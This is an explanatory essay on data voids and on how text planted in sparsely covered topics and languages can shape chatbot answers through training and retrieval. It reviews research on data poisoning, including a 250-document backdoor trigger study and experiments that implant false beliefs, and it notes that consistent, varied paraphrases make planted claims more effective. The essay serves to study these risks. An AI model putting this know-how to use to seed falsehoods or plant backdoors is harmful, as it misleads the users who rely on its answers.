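# Data voids in low-resource languages and niche topics, and the text planted in them

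## What a data void is and how its text reaches a language model

A data void is a query, topic, name or language for which little or no reliable text is available. Michael Golebiewski, of Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term for searches that turn up few useful results or none. He and danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society, described the problem in a short paper in 2018 and a longer report in 2019. Data voids have since become a problem for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from text that developers collect largely from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. One more page changes little when a subject already has thousands of independent pages, but it makes up a quarter of the available pages when there were only three before.

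In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) compare searching for "basketball" with searching for "underwater basket weaving". Far more people write about basketball, so a search engine has far more pages to choose from. A random string of letters returns nothing. A long tail of rare queries falls between these extremes, and for those the engine has only a few results, often poor ones. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines of the time never showed users a message that there was too little information, because their designers had built them to always return something. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page of results, so a manipulator needed to capture only a few places on the first page. According to boyd, users of online forums were already discussing in 2016 how to capture terms that few people used.

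Seeded text is text that someone publishes to influence what AI systems learn or retrieve. Competing text is other available text on the same subject that gives a different account. In a data void, seeded text has little competing text.

### Five ways a void opens

Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* (2019) lists five types of void, up from three in the shorter 2018 edition, sorted mostly by how the gap arises.

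Breaking news opens a data void around a name that almost nobody had searched for before. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link first the town and then the gunman to "Antifa", the militant anti-fascist left. They soon influenced the first page of search results, and within hours Newsweek had put the claim in a headline. The headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the attribution.

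Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators surround with their own content before pushing them into wider use. The usual example is "crisis actors", which conspiracy forums applied to survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, falsely suggesting that they had been performing. EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Filling the Data Void* that the phrase already referred to people who play victims in emergency drills.

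Outdated terms are terms that most writers have stopped using but some people still search for. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the five types to chatbots in an experiment described later, gives the example of "social justice". Activists and institutions used the term less, and hostile writers filled the gap with talk of "social justice warriors". Fragmented concepts are single subjects described in two different vocabularies. During a scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned separate clusters of pages with different political framings. Problematic queries, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", contain a false or hateful premise. Historians of the Holocaust seldom write pages that answer a question phrased that way.

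These voids may not be as empty as the name suggests. EC and colleagues compared Google search trends with news archives and Wikipedia edits for several known cases. After Sutherland Springs, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or even days after searches had died down, though the San Antonio Express and a few blogs were quicker. They think a mixture of good information and garbage dominates the first hours of a news event. Reliable text may therefore exist but be displaced in the search results.

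### Unused voids, accidents and deliberate filling

Most data voids do no harm because hardly anyone searches the terms or tries to exploit them. Golebiewski and boyd's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both showed counts of tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly pages that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. In February 2018 Bing recorded only a handful of searches for it, probably the researchers' own. Someone with a new website and a little search engine optimisation (the craft of getting pages to rank highly) could have taken over the first page fairly easily, but nobody had a reason to.

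Text can also fill a data void by accident, without anyone planting it. In 2024, just after Google opened AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States, users began sharing an answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's *AI Overviews* explains that practically nobody had asked this before and that hardly any serious pages dealt with it. The summary drew on one of the only sites that did address the question, that of a geological software provider that had republished a satirical article about it.

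Deliberate filling looks much the same from outside, but differs in who wrote the text and why. In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina. He wrote in his manifesto that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and that the first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. According to Golebiewski and boyd, no one outside such circles made websites with that phrase. The manifesto is Roof's own account, so it is fair evidence of what he found but weak evidence of what changed him. News coverage later filled the search results for the phrase with other material, and white nationalists switched to different wording. Golebiewski and boyd classed the case under problematic search terms in 2018, while both EC and colleagues and Guerra and colleagues class it as a strategic new term, but the types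 overlap and the choice of label matters little.

The 2018 paper also counted image searches for "CEO", which returned dozens of white men, as a data void that reflects prejudice without any attacker. That case falls outside the definition used here because pictures of chief executives are plentiful but skewed.

### Who could notice an error

Text can be scarce in several ways, which differ in who can tell that an answer is wrong. A low-resource language has little digital text, however many people speak it. Millions of people may be able to spot a false sentence in it at a glance, but little of their writing is on the web, and often nobody at the company behind the chatbot can read the language. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Golebiewski and boyd said data voids would probably be a greater concern outside English, though they had studied English.

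When a term is new, any reader can understand a page about it but has nothing to check it against. Guerra and colleagues imagine a seller who invents a supplement called "Ulvexa", publishes a few pages about it and mentions it in a forum for parents. At first, only the seller knows what the name refers to. False claims about a new term go uncorrected until an outsider takes an interest. The term "crisis actors", for example, received broad news coverage only in 2018, after another school shooting.

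Little-known people, organisations and places have someone who knows the truth about them and badly wants it told, but that person rarely sees what strangers read and may have no audience. Robbie Parker, whose daughter died in the Sandy Hook shooting, knew first-hand that he was not a crisis actor. Yet as of August 2019, almost seven years later, the top YouTube result for his name was still a video that called him one, according to passages that Nieman Lab reproduces.

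### The training route

Text can get into a chatbot's answer by two routes, and training is the slower one. A developer begins by assembling a pretraining corpus, the large body of mostly web text on which a language model first trains. Programs called crawlers gather the pages by following links. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archives anyone may use, collected 2.10 billion pages between 2 and 18 June 2026 and released them on 22 June. About 479 million of the addresses were new to its crawls. Collection is therefore quick, and a crawler can pick up a page about Harrold-Oklaunion even if nobody ever searches for the town. This means that the 2019 report's reasoning, that voids are generally no liability until searches rise, does not fully apply to training.

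Developers then filter the text they have collected, and planted text has to get through these filters to reach the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists deduplication and classification among the methods it used for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Deduplication removes repeated text, so a thousand copies of one planted article may be reduced to one. Classification sorts text automatically, and developers commonly use it to remove spam and other unwanted pages.

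Software then splits the surviving text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and predicts. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The model does not store copies of the pages, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from them. Its learned knowledge is what it can state without searching. If the corpus contains only one passage about the founding of a village, every adjustment that bears directly on that fact comes from that passage.

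Data poisoning means adding text to training data to change how the trained model behaves. Some researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for mass publication meant to influence large language models (LLMs), and they have applied it mainly to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites.

This route takes months, even when it is quick. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with training data that end in June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. The training data of Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 end in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so none of these models could have learned from a page during training if it went online in February. If the publisher later deletes a page, whatever a model has already learned from it remains until developers retrain or replace the model.

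### The retrieval route

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. A search engine has already crawled the web and built an index, a stored catalogue of pages and the words on them. A search-connected chatbot turns the user's question into search queries and gets back a list of pages from such an index. Its software opens some of them and gives the model their text along with the question, and the model writes a summary. Guerra and colleagues note that this may take several rounds of searching. Retrieval doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so a planted page can shape an answer without any data poisoning. The attacker in their study can only publish on the web.

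A data void can fill within days, and sometimes within hours, as at Sutherland Springs. Nieman Lab describes a 2004 contest in which the organisers announced a phrase that existed nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes for the top Google result. New listings appeared daily. Anil Dash, a well-known blogger, won with a single post that he asked his readers to link to, and it was still in first place fifteen years later. His standing mattered more than the optimisers' tricks. Guerra and colleagues distinguish between an old domain that search engines index automatically, a new one that its owner submits by hand, and a new one that waits to be discovered. The last may take much longer than a few days to be indexed.

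Google says that it built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up, and that they therefore generally do not make things up as other language-model products might. This helps prevent errors on well-covered subjects. In a data void, however, the top results may be the planted page or the satire about rocks, and a summary that reports them accurately can still be wrong.

A model does not necessarily repeat a claim that appears in a corpus or a list of results, and it may repeat one only to reject it. Researchers can find out whether readers believe a claim only by studying readers. Saying that a model "believes" a claim is shorthand for saying that it gives the claim as true even when the question is worded differently and contains no hint of the claim.

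### What a single answer leaves out

Someone who searches for Harrold-Oklaunion can see that something is wrong, because the page of links contains a weather service, a telephone directory, a land-price site and little else. Guerra and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answer hides such signs. The parent who asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for a child gets fluent paragraphs and a handful of citations, much like the answer to a question about aspirin, but the citations may all lead back to the seller.

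The older page of links also gave users little warning. EC and colleagues cite research in which most users took a high rank as a sign of credibility. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries from social media through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a warning banner, nearly always one about poor matches. The banner about unreliable results appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, while the average quality of the results hardly changed.

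A careful reader of search results could see the evidence and weigh it, but someone reading a chatbot's answer sees only the pages the model cited and has to repeat the search to learn that there were no others.

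## How many documents a model needs to learn something

A planted page that gets through the filters into the pretraining corpus changes a chatbot's answers only if the model learns from it, and one page is seldom enough. The number needed depends on what the model has to learn and how much the wording varies between pages. In experiments, it has ranged from about ten exposures to several thousand documents. An exposure is each time the model trains on a passage that states the fact, so a page used twice in training counts as two.

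### How repeated prediction stores a fact

Suppose the corpus has one sentence saying that a village dates from 1783. When training reaches the year, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and it may give "1783" one chance in a thousand. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually follows, so an improbable year brings a large penalty. But a single adjustment still leaves "1783" improbable. The model will normally state the year only once it is more probable than the alternatives, which takes many such adjustments.

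Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process step by step. They resumed training two sizes of OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The two had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers had GPT-4 write passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars under someone called Zorgon, and inserted them into the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. Each step is one adjustment of the parameters, here based on a batch of 2,048 text sequences.

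To measure how well the model learned new facts, the researchers tracked the log probability it gave to the correct endings of a set of test sentences. This rose sharply after each exposure and fell again while the model trained on other text, though the gains from repeated exposures added up. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But versions that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than versions that had trained on 170 billion.

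Forgetting followed a regular curve. Let R be the share of the total gain that survives t steps after its peak. Chang and colleagues found that R falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

The model therefore loses about as much between step 10 and step 100 as between step 100 and step 1,000. In the version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on about 500 billion tokens, the constant a for exact sentences was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases.

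If the line continues, the gain eventually falls to zero. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between exposures. When passages about a fact are further apart than that, the gain from each one disappears before the next arrives, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. The threshold is an extrapolation from one kind of controlled experiment, and the researchers expect it to differ between facts. It also depends on the developer's settings. When the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the interval shrank by a factor of dozens. Still, the threshold is a plausible reason why a model would usually learn nothing usable from a handful of pages shuffled into trillions of tokens.

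### Accuracy against the number of documents

The best-known count of documents comes from a study of an earlier generation of models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in a model's training data mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents containing both Dante and Florence. They used software that recognises names in text, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of training data.

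Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, did not help predict accuracy on the rarest questions. A planted page therefore has to connect the name with the claim. A hundred pages that only mention a village probably do little to teach a model a false story about its founder.

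The count is rough because many "relevant" documents do not contain the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300, 33% held enough information to answer the question and another 27% held something useful. Of ten counted documents, perhaps only three or four state the answer. On the other hand, a quarter of the questions at that level got a correct answer, and some of those may have been easy to guess.

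Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. To test the effect of document count directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages, then chose 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every relevant document and trained the model again. Performance fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had not learned those answers either. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model was slightly worse overall, but that can hardly explain the difference between common and rare facts.

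Larger models did better throughout. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend to estimate how large BLOOM would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their analysis gives a quintillion parameters (10¹⁸), but their introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The largest model in the data had 176 billion parameters, so neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast. The shape of the curve within the measured range is more reliable.

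In a newer experiment, *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) controlled exactly how many times a model saw each fact. They invented 20,000 people, wrote short biographies of them from templates, and mixed these into ordinary educational web text. Each person had between 1 and 256 biographies, and the biographies made up 7.2% of the one billion training tokens. The model seldom learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to about 100.

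These models were tiny, with about 42 million parameters, and the test was lenient. Lu and Zhang gave the model the opening of a sentence from the training templates and checked only the first token of the completion. Chang and colleagues showed that larger models gain more per exposure, so a current chatbot might need fewer. But real corpora spread a subject's pages much more thinly, which raises the number needed. The range of 10 to 100 is best read as an order of magnitude for a neatly stated fact about a person whom no other text mentions.

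Lu and Zhang mainly studied a cheaper way of training, in which some developers now do much of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones. These developers judge the result by the average prediction penalty over a sample of text. On web text the penalty rose by only about 2%, yet the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to recall the same facts. When the researchers compared the two models at equal penalty, the 4-bit model still needed 1.22 times as many. The average barely reflects this difference because common facts dominate it. If a corpus has equal numbers of people at each of nine exposure levels, doubling from 1 to 256, the people at the highest level account for half of all the tokens that state facts. A developer who relies on the average could therefore miss a change in how easily the model learns obscure facts, true or planted.

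Scarcity matters much less when the text is in the model's prompt. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested whether models with about 125 million parameters could tell a sensible use of a rare word from a nonsensical one. For words that had occurred between one and seven times in training, almost all the models improved when the prompt included a single training sentence containing the word, even though they had already trained on that sentence. A document that taught a model little during training can therefore still be useful in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues saw the same pattern with whole paragraphs. GPT-Neo models that received passages from Wikipedia no longer did especially badly on rare facts.

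### Why varied wording helps

A model can memorise a text perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on all the biographies and then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half.

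With one biography per person, the models could continue the biographies almost flawlessly, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. They still answered few of the test questions. A bigger model, with 682 million parameters, did no better after 1,350 passes through the same texts. Variety made the difference:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers in the test |
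|---|---|
| One text | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at successive points in the biography. When the model had seen one text per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the whole run of preceding words, including the person's birthday and university, and a question that gives only the name leaves those details out. With five varied and shuffled texts per person, the classifier could predict the employer almost perfectly right after the person's name, because the name was the only detail that always came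 before the employer.

Copying one article a thousand times is therefore a poor method for a seeder, even before deduplication removes the copies. Chang and colleagues' results support this less strongly. Identical copies at first raised the probability of the right words more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot the copies faster, and by the end of the run the gains were similar. Chang and colleagues scored the completion of a statement, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li required a full answer to a question, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot.

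The 9.7% figure probably overstates how much variety a commercial model needs. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the practice questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, test accuracy reached 86.6% with a single biography per person. They also found that training on varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, improved answers about people who had only one. Web training data includes many differently worded accounts of famous people and many pages of questions and answers, so a model trained on it may learn more from a single page about an unknown person than a model that starts from nothing.

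Varied versions of a text are easy to produce. Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to have a small language model rewrite rare but important texts before training, and note that the rewriting model doesn't need to know the facts itself. Anyone who wants to spread a false story can use the same method.

### The 250-document study

Most earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, even a tenth of one percent is a billion planted tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether the percentage matters at all. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

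The researchers tried to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, in this case the word SUDO in angle brackets. To make each poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document and added the trigger, followed by 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokeniser's vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it.

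The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for balancing model size against data, so the smallest model had 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

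To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as clear deterioration. No model reliably acquired the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250, with an average rise of more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did at its standard amount of data. The larger model's 250 poisoned documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its corpus, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

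The timing within each run supports the same conclusion. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. In the 600-million-parameter model it began somewhat later, but at about the same document count whether the model trained on half, the standard amount or double the data. The 100 documents that failed may therefore have been only slightly too few for the larger models.

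Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Poisoned text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 examples produced the German switch more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

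The results are strong within these limits, but 13 billion parameters is small for a current chatbot. The amount of data per parameter was also low. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in Chang and colleagues' experiment had trained on up to 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly six times what Souly and colleagues gave to a model almost twice its size. Souly and colleagues also put every poisoned document into the training data themselves. In practice, each document would have to pass a developer's filters, which can easily catch pages that turn into random characters. Anthropic itself says that attackers' main difficulty has been getting their text into the training set, not writing enough of it.

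Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German-switch backdoor in Pythia. To imitate the alignment stage, in which developers train a model to behave acceptably, the researchers fine-tuned on German questions with English answers, and the switch almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to cut its success rate below 30%. Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown an attack that survives a realistic training process from beginning to end.

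There is some tension between this study and the learnability threshold. The largest model's training data contained one poisoned document about every billion tokens, compared with one every 48 million for the smallest model at its standard amount of data, but the wider spacing did not visibly weaken the attack. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which could compensate. But the attack also succeeded when the 600-million-parameter model was trained on twice as much data. One possible explanation is that ordinary text rarely disturbs what a model has learned about a string that never appears in it, whereas text about thousands of other villages and years keeps interfering with what the model has learned about one village's founding date. Neither experiment tested this.

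### From gibberish to a false claim

The study does not show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot assert any falsehood, though readers could infer this from PC Gamer, which reported it as evidence that influencing a model's behaviour is much easier than people had thought. Both the trigger and the outcome in the experiment limit what it shows.

The trigger was a rare string, so the clean data didn't teach the models to expect anything else after it. Only the models' general tendency to continue text coherently worked against the poisoned documents. Early in training, this tendency made the output after the trigger more orderly, and the output turned to gibberish only once the poisoned documents had accumulated. By contrast, a false claim about vaccines or a head of state would compete with thousands of pages that give a different account. How much such competing text matters is a separate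 question.

Gibberish is also unusually easy to teach. Souly and colleagues class it among behaviours in which a trigger makes the model's output collapse, and they treat "belief manipulation" as more complicated. Each poisoned document supplied hundreds of random tokens in a row, all of which trained the model to produce the same kind of disorder. A sentence that names a false founder for a village has only a few tokens for the name, and the model has to reproduce them exactly. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to more complex behaviours, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training.

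An attacker wants a backdoor to be narrow but a false belief to be broad. The German switch rarely responded to strings that only resembled its trigger, and the researchers counted this as a success for the attacker. With a false belief about who founded a village, the model should name the wrong founder when a tourist asks who built the village or a pupil asks about local history, and it should include the village when someone asks for a list of towns that this founder established. A model can learn a text narrowly without learning it broadly, as Allen-Zhu and Li's single-text models did when they reproduced each biography but could not use the information in it.

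Counting documents, rather than measuring their share of the training data, does carry over, at least tentatively. If the absolute number matters more, an obscure subject does not become safer when a developer adds another trillion tokens about other things, because the planted pages may shrink as a percentage without losing their effect. Next-token prediction also does not itself check whether a statement is true. The government of Mars and the thousands of invented graduates were all fictional, and models learned about them in the ordinary way. The experiments that used them are therefore closer than the SUDO trigger to the case of a planted falsehood on a subject that nothing else covers. They suggest that tens or hundreds of varied passages could be enough, although none of them tested this on a full-sized commercial chatbot.

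The encouraging results on alignment do not fully carry over to data voids either. The German switch disappeared when the researchers trained directly against it, using examples of that behaviour. A developer can write such examples to discourage gibberish or unwanted German, but would have to know that a false founding story about a village of 500 people existed before correcting it the same way.

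Unlike an invented village, a real one usually has at least a census entry, a map listing or a paragraph in a county history. A seeder's 250 varied pages about the village may outnumber the accurate ones by fifty to one, but the model will have trained on both.

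## Why text without competing text has more effect

During pretraining, a model's predictions move towards the proportions in its data. If there are 250 seeded pages about a village and only five accurate ones, simple theory predicts that the model will almost always give the seeded story. If there were 50,000 accurate pages, the same 250 would have little effect.

### Proportions in the data

Suppose that s seeded documents name one founder and n competing documents name another, in otherwise identical sentences. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the seeded name, which leaves 1 − p for the other. Each seeded document raises the score of the seeded name in proportion to 1 − p, because a model that already expects the name has little left to learn. Each competing document lowers the score in proportion to p. Training settles where these adjustments cancel out:

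s(1 − p) = n·p, so p = s/(s + n)

With 50 seeded documents and no competing ones, the seeded name has a probability of 100%. The probability falls to 50% with 50 competing documents and to about 1% with 5,000. In that last case, 50 more seeded documents would raise it only to about 2%.

What users read also depends on how the chatbot selects an answer. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, a claim with a 1% probability appears in about one answer in a hundred. If it always gives the most probable answer, that claim never appears, but a claim with a 51% probability appears every time. With this second method, a few competing pages can change which claim users see when the two claims are almost equally probable.

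The formula sets no minimum number of documents, so even a single unopposed page gives 100%. It describes the result training would reach after enough exposures, but whether it does depends on the absolute number of documents.

*DYNAMICQA* (2024) similarly predicts that a model whose corpus has several versions of a fact will spread its probability over several answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the effect of the proportions directly by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one version, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. When these were as common as the correct solutions, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct ones between 49.3% and 50.7% of the probability, almost exactly what the formula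 predicts. Models trained only on correct solutions gave them 96% to 99%.

Training therefore did not favour the truth over a consistent falsehood. Inconsistent errors did worse than consistent ones. Krestnikov paired each correct solution with one, two or four random errors, for which the formula predicts that the correct solution will get 50%, 33% and 20% respectively. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 56%, 45% and 36%. Comparing only solutions of equal length narrowed the larger gaps but did not close them. A seeder avoids this disadvantage by telling the same false story everywhere. Otherwise accurate pages that disagree about a village's founding date may reduce one another's effect.

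The one exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. It lost some probability to the correct answer, and Krestnikov could not explain why. He also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan", for example, and again found no preference for the original. But these models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, and he makes no claims about those.

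### Why documents do not count equally

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on two contradictory versions of the biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each version had five texts, so the formula predicts an even split. Instead, the model preferred newspaper style to novel style in 63.9% of comparisons, newspaper style to social media style in 60.7%, and correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%. In a separate comparison, larger models more strongly preferred newspaper style to social media style.

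The researchers then put the names of invented newspapers at the start of the biographies. For some of the people, additional texts mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model came to prefer that group even for other people, about whom it had only one text from each side. A source could therefore gain weight in a data void by being right about well-documented subjects. A nine-to-one ratio of supporting texts even reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels. The researchers tested this only in fine-tuning on invented biographies, not in pretraining.

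Text can also compete without contradicting the seeded claim. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes how common knowledge crowds out rarer knowledge that appears in similar wording. The error rate R rises with the logarithm of relative popularity:

R(P) = α · log(P/P₀)

P is how many times more common the dominant knowledge is, and P₀ is the value of P at which the fitted line starts from zero. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to the error rate. An earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuned five models and found that errors rose with the imbalance and that larger models made more of them. Even if no other text competes directly with fifty pages about a village's founder, a model could still name a famous founder from a nearby town.

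Post-training can change the answer again. A chatbot trained to say when it lacks an answer may decline to name a founder even when the seeded name is the most probable continuation, or it may give an answer based on similar places. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a test in which researchers trained a small open model on false versions of facts, such as Paris as the capital of Germany. Weak prior knowledge allowed the false answers but did not guarantee them. For facts the model had not already learned, it gave the false answer 55.6% of the time, the right answer 7.1% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases.

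### Claims that conflict with prior knowledge

A model may repeat a planted claim when asked about it directly but drop it when questioned further. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls a belief deep when the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 varied documents that presented it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

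The claims fell into four groups by how much they contradicted what the model had already learned. A separate test on a smaller model used a probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal state, to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Type of claim | Example | What contradicts it | Did the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data | No |
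| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Text about the event | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science | Yes |

Most implanted claims outside the egregious group survived strong challenges. When the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, its support for the claims fell only slightly. It also kept supporting the claims through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. A model trained on the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F also used 450°F in practical tasks.

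Models accepted the egregious claims inconsistently. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Less plausible claims also needed more documents. Models usually began to agree with a false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and agreement with the egregious claims kept rising beyond that. These numbers come from adding claims to a finished assistant, so they do not translate directly into numbers of web pages.

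The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility predicted success less well. This suggests that existing knowledge reduces the effect of new text.

However, the experiment does not show that the resistance comes from the number of competing documents, because the false claims that nothing in the training data contradicted were also very plausible. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. Before the implanting, the model already leaned towards many of these false versions. It also declined to answer about half the time, because the events came after its training data. After the implanting, it declined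 about a fifth of the time, so the planted text changed whether the model answered as well as what it said.

The results for claims about earlier events fit less well with the idea that planted text has more effect in data voids. The model had presumably trained on accurate reports of some of these events, yet most of the claims took hold firmly. But the researchers added 40,000 documents at the end of training and did not deliberately mix in accurate reports about the same events. Someone whose planted pages are scattered through pretraining has neither advantage.

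Slocum and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether the planted documents cited respected institutions, invented ones or none. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models give some sources more weight. A source's record may matter only when the training data contains two contradictory versions, as Li and colleagues' data did.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared training models on 10,000 documents per fact with stating claims in a prompt to models trained to treat such claims as true. In long conversations, models gave up beliefs from the prompt more easily than beliefs from the training documents.

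### Repeating a claim and acting on it

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) chose to test the capitals of countries because false claims about them compete with a great deal of accurate text. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each targeted country, and trained matching models on the true statements. Given a choice between the true and false capitals, the models trained on the false statements selected the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

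Training on the planted claim had less effect in a guessing game. A program displayed eight cities and asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program then chose the city that best fitted the answers. The training increased the choice of the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, most in the smallest model. Most choices did not follow the planted claim, though the training also led to other wrong choices.

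Older knowledge about capitals may have survived and guided the answers in the game. But the training sentences were short and repetitive, and Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims affected indirect reasoning more when the training documents were more varied. The gap could therefore be due to the narrowness of the planted text rather than to competing text.

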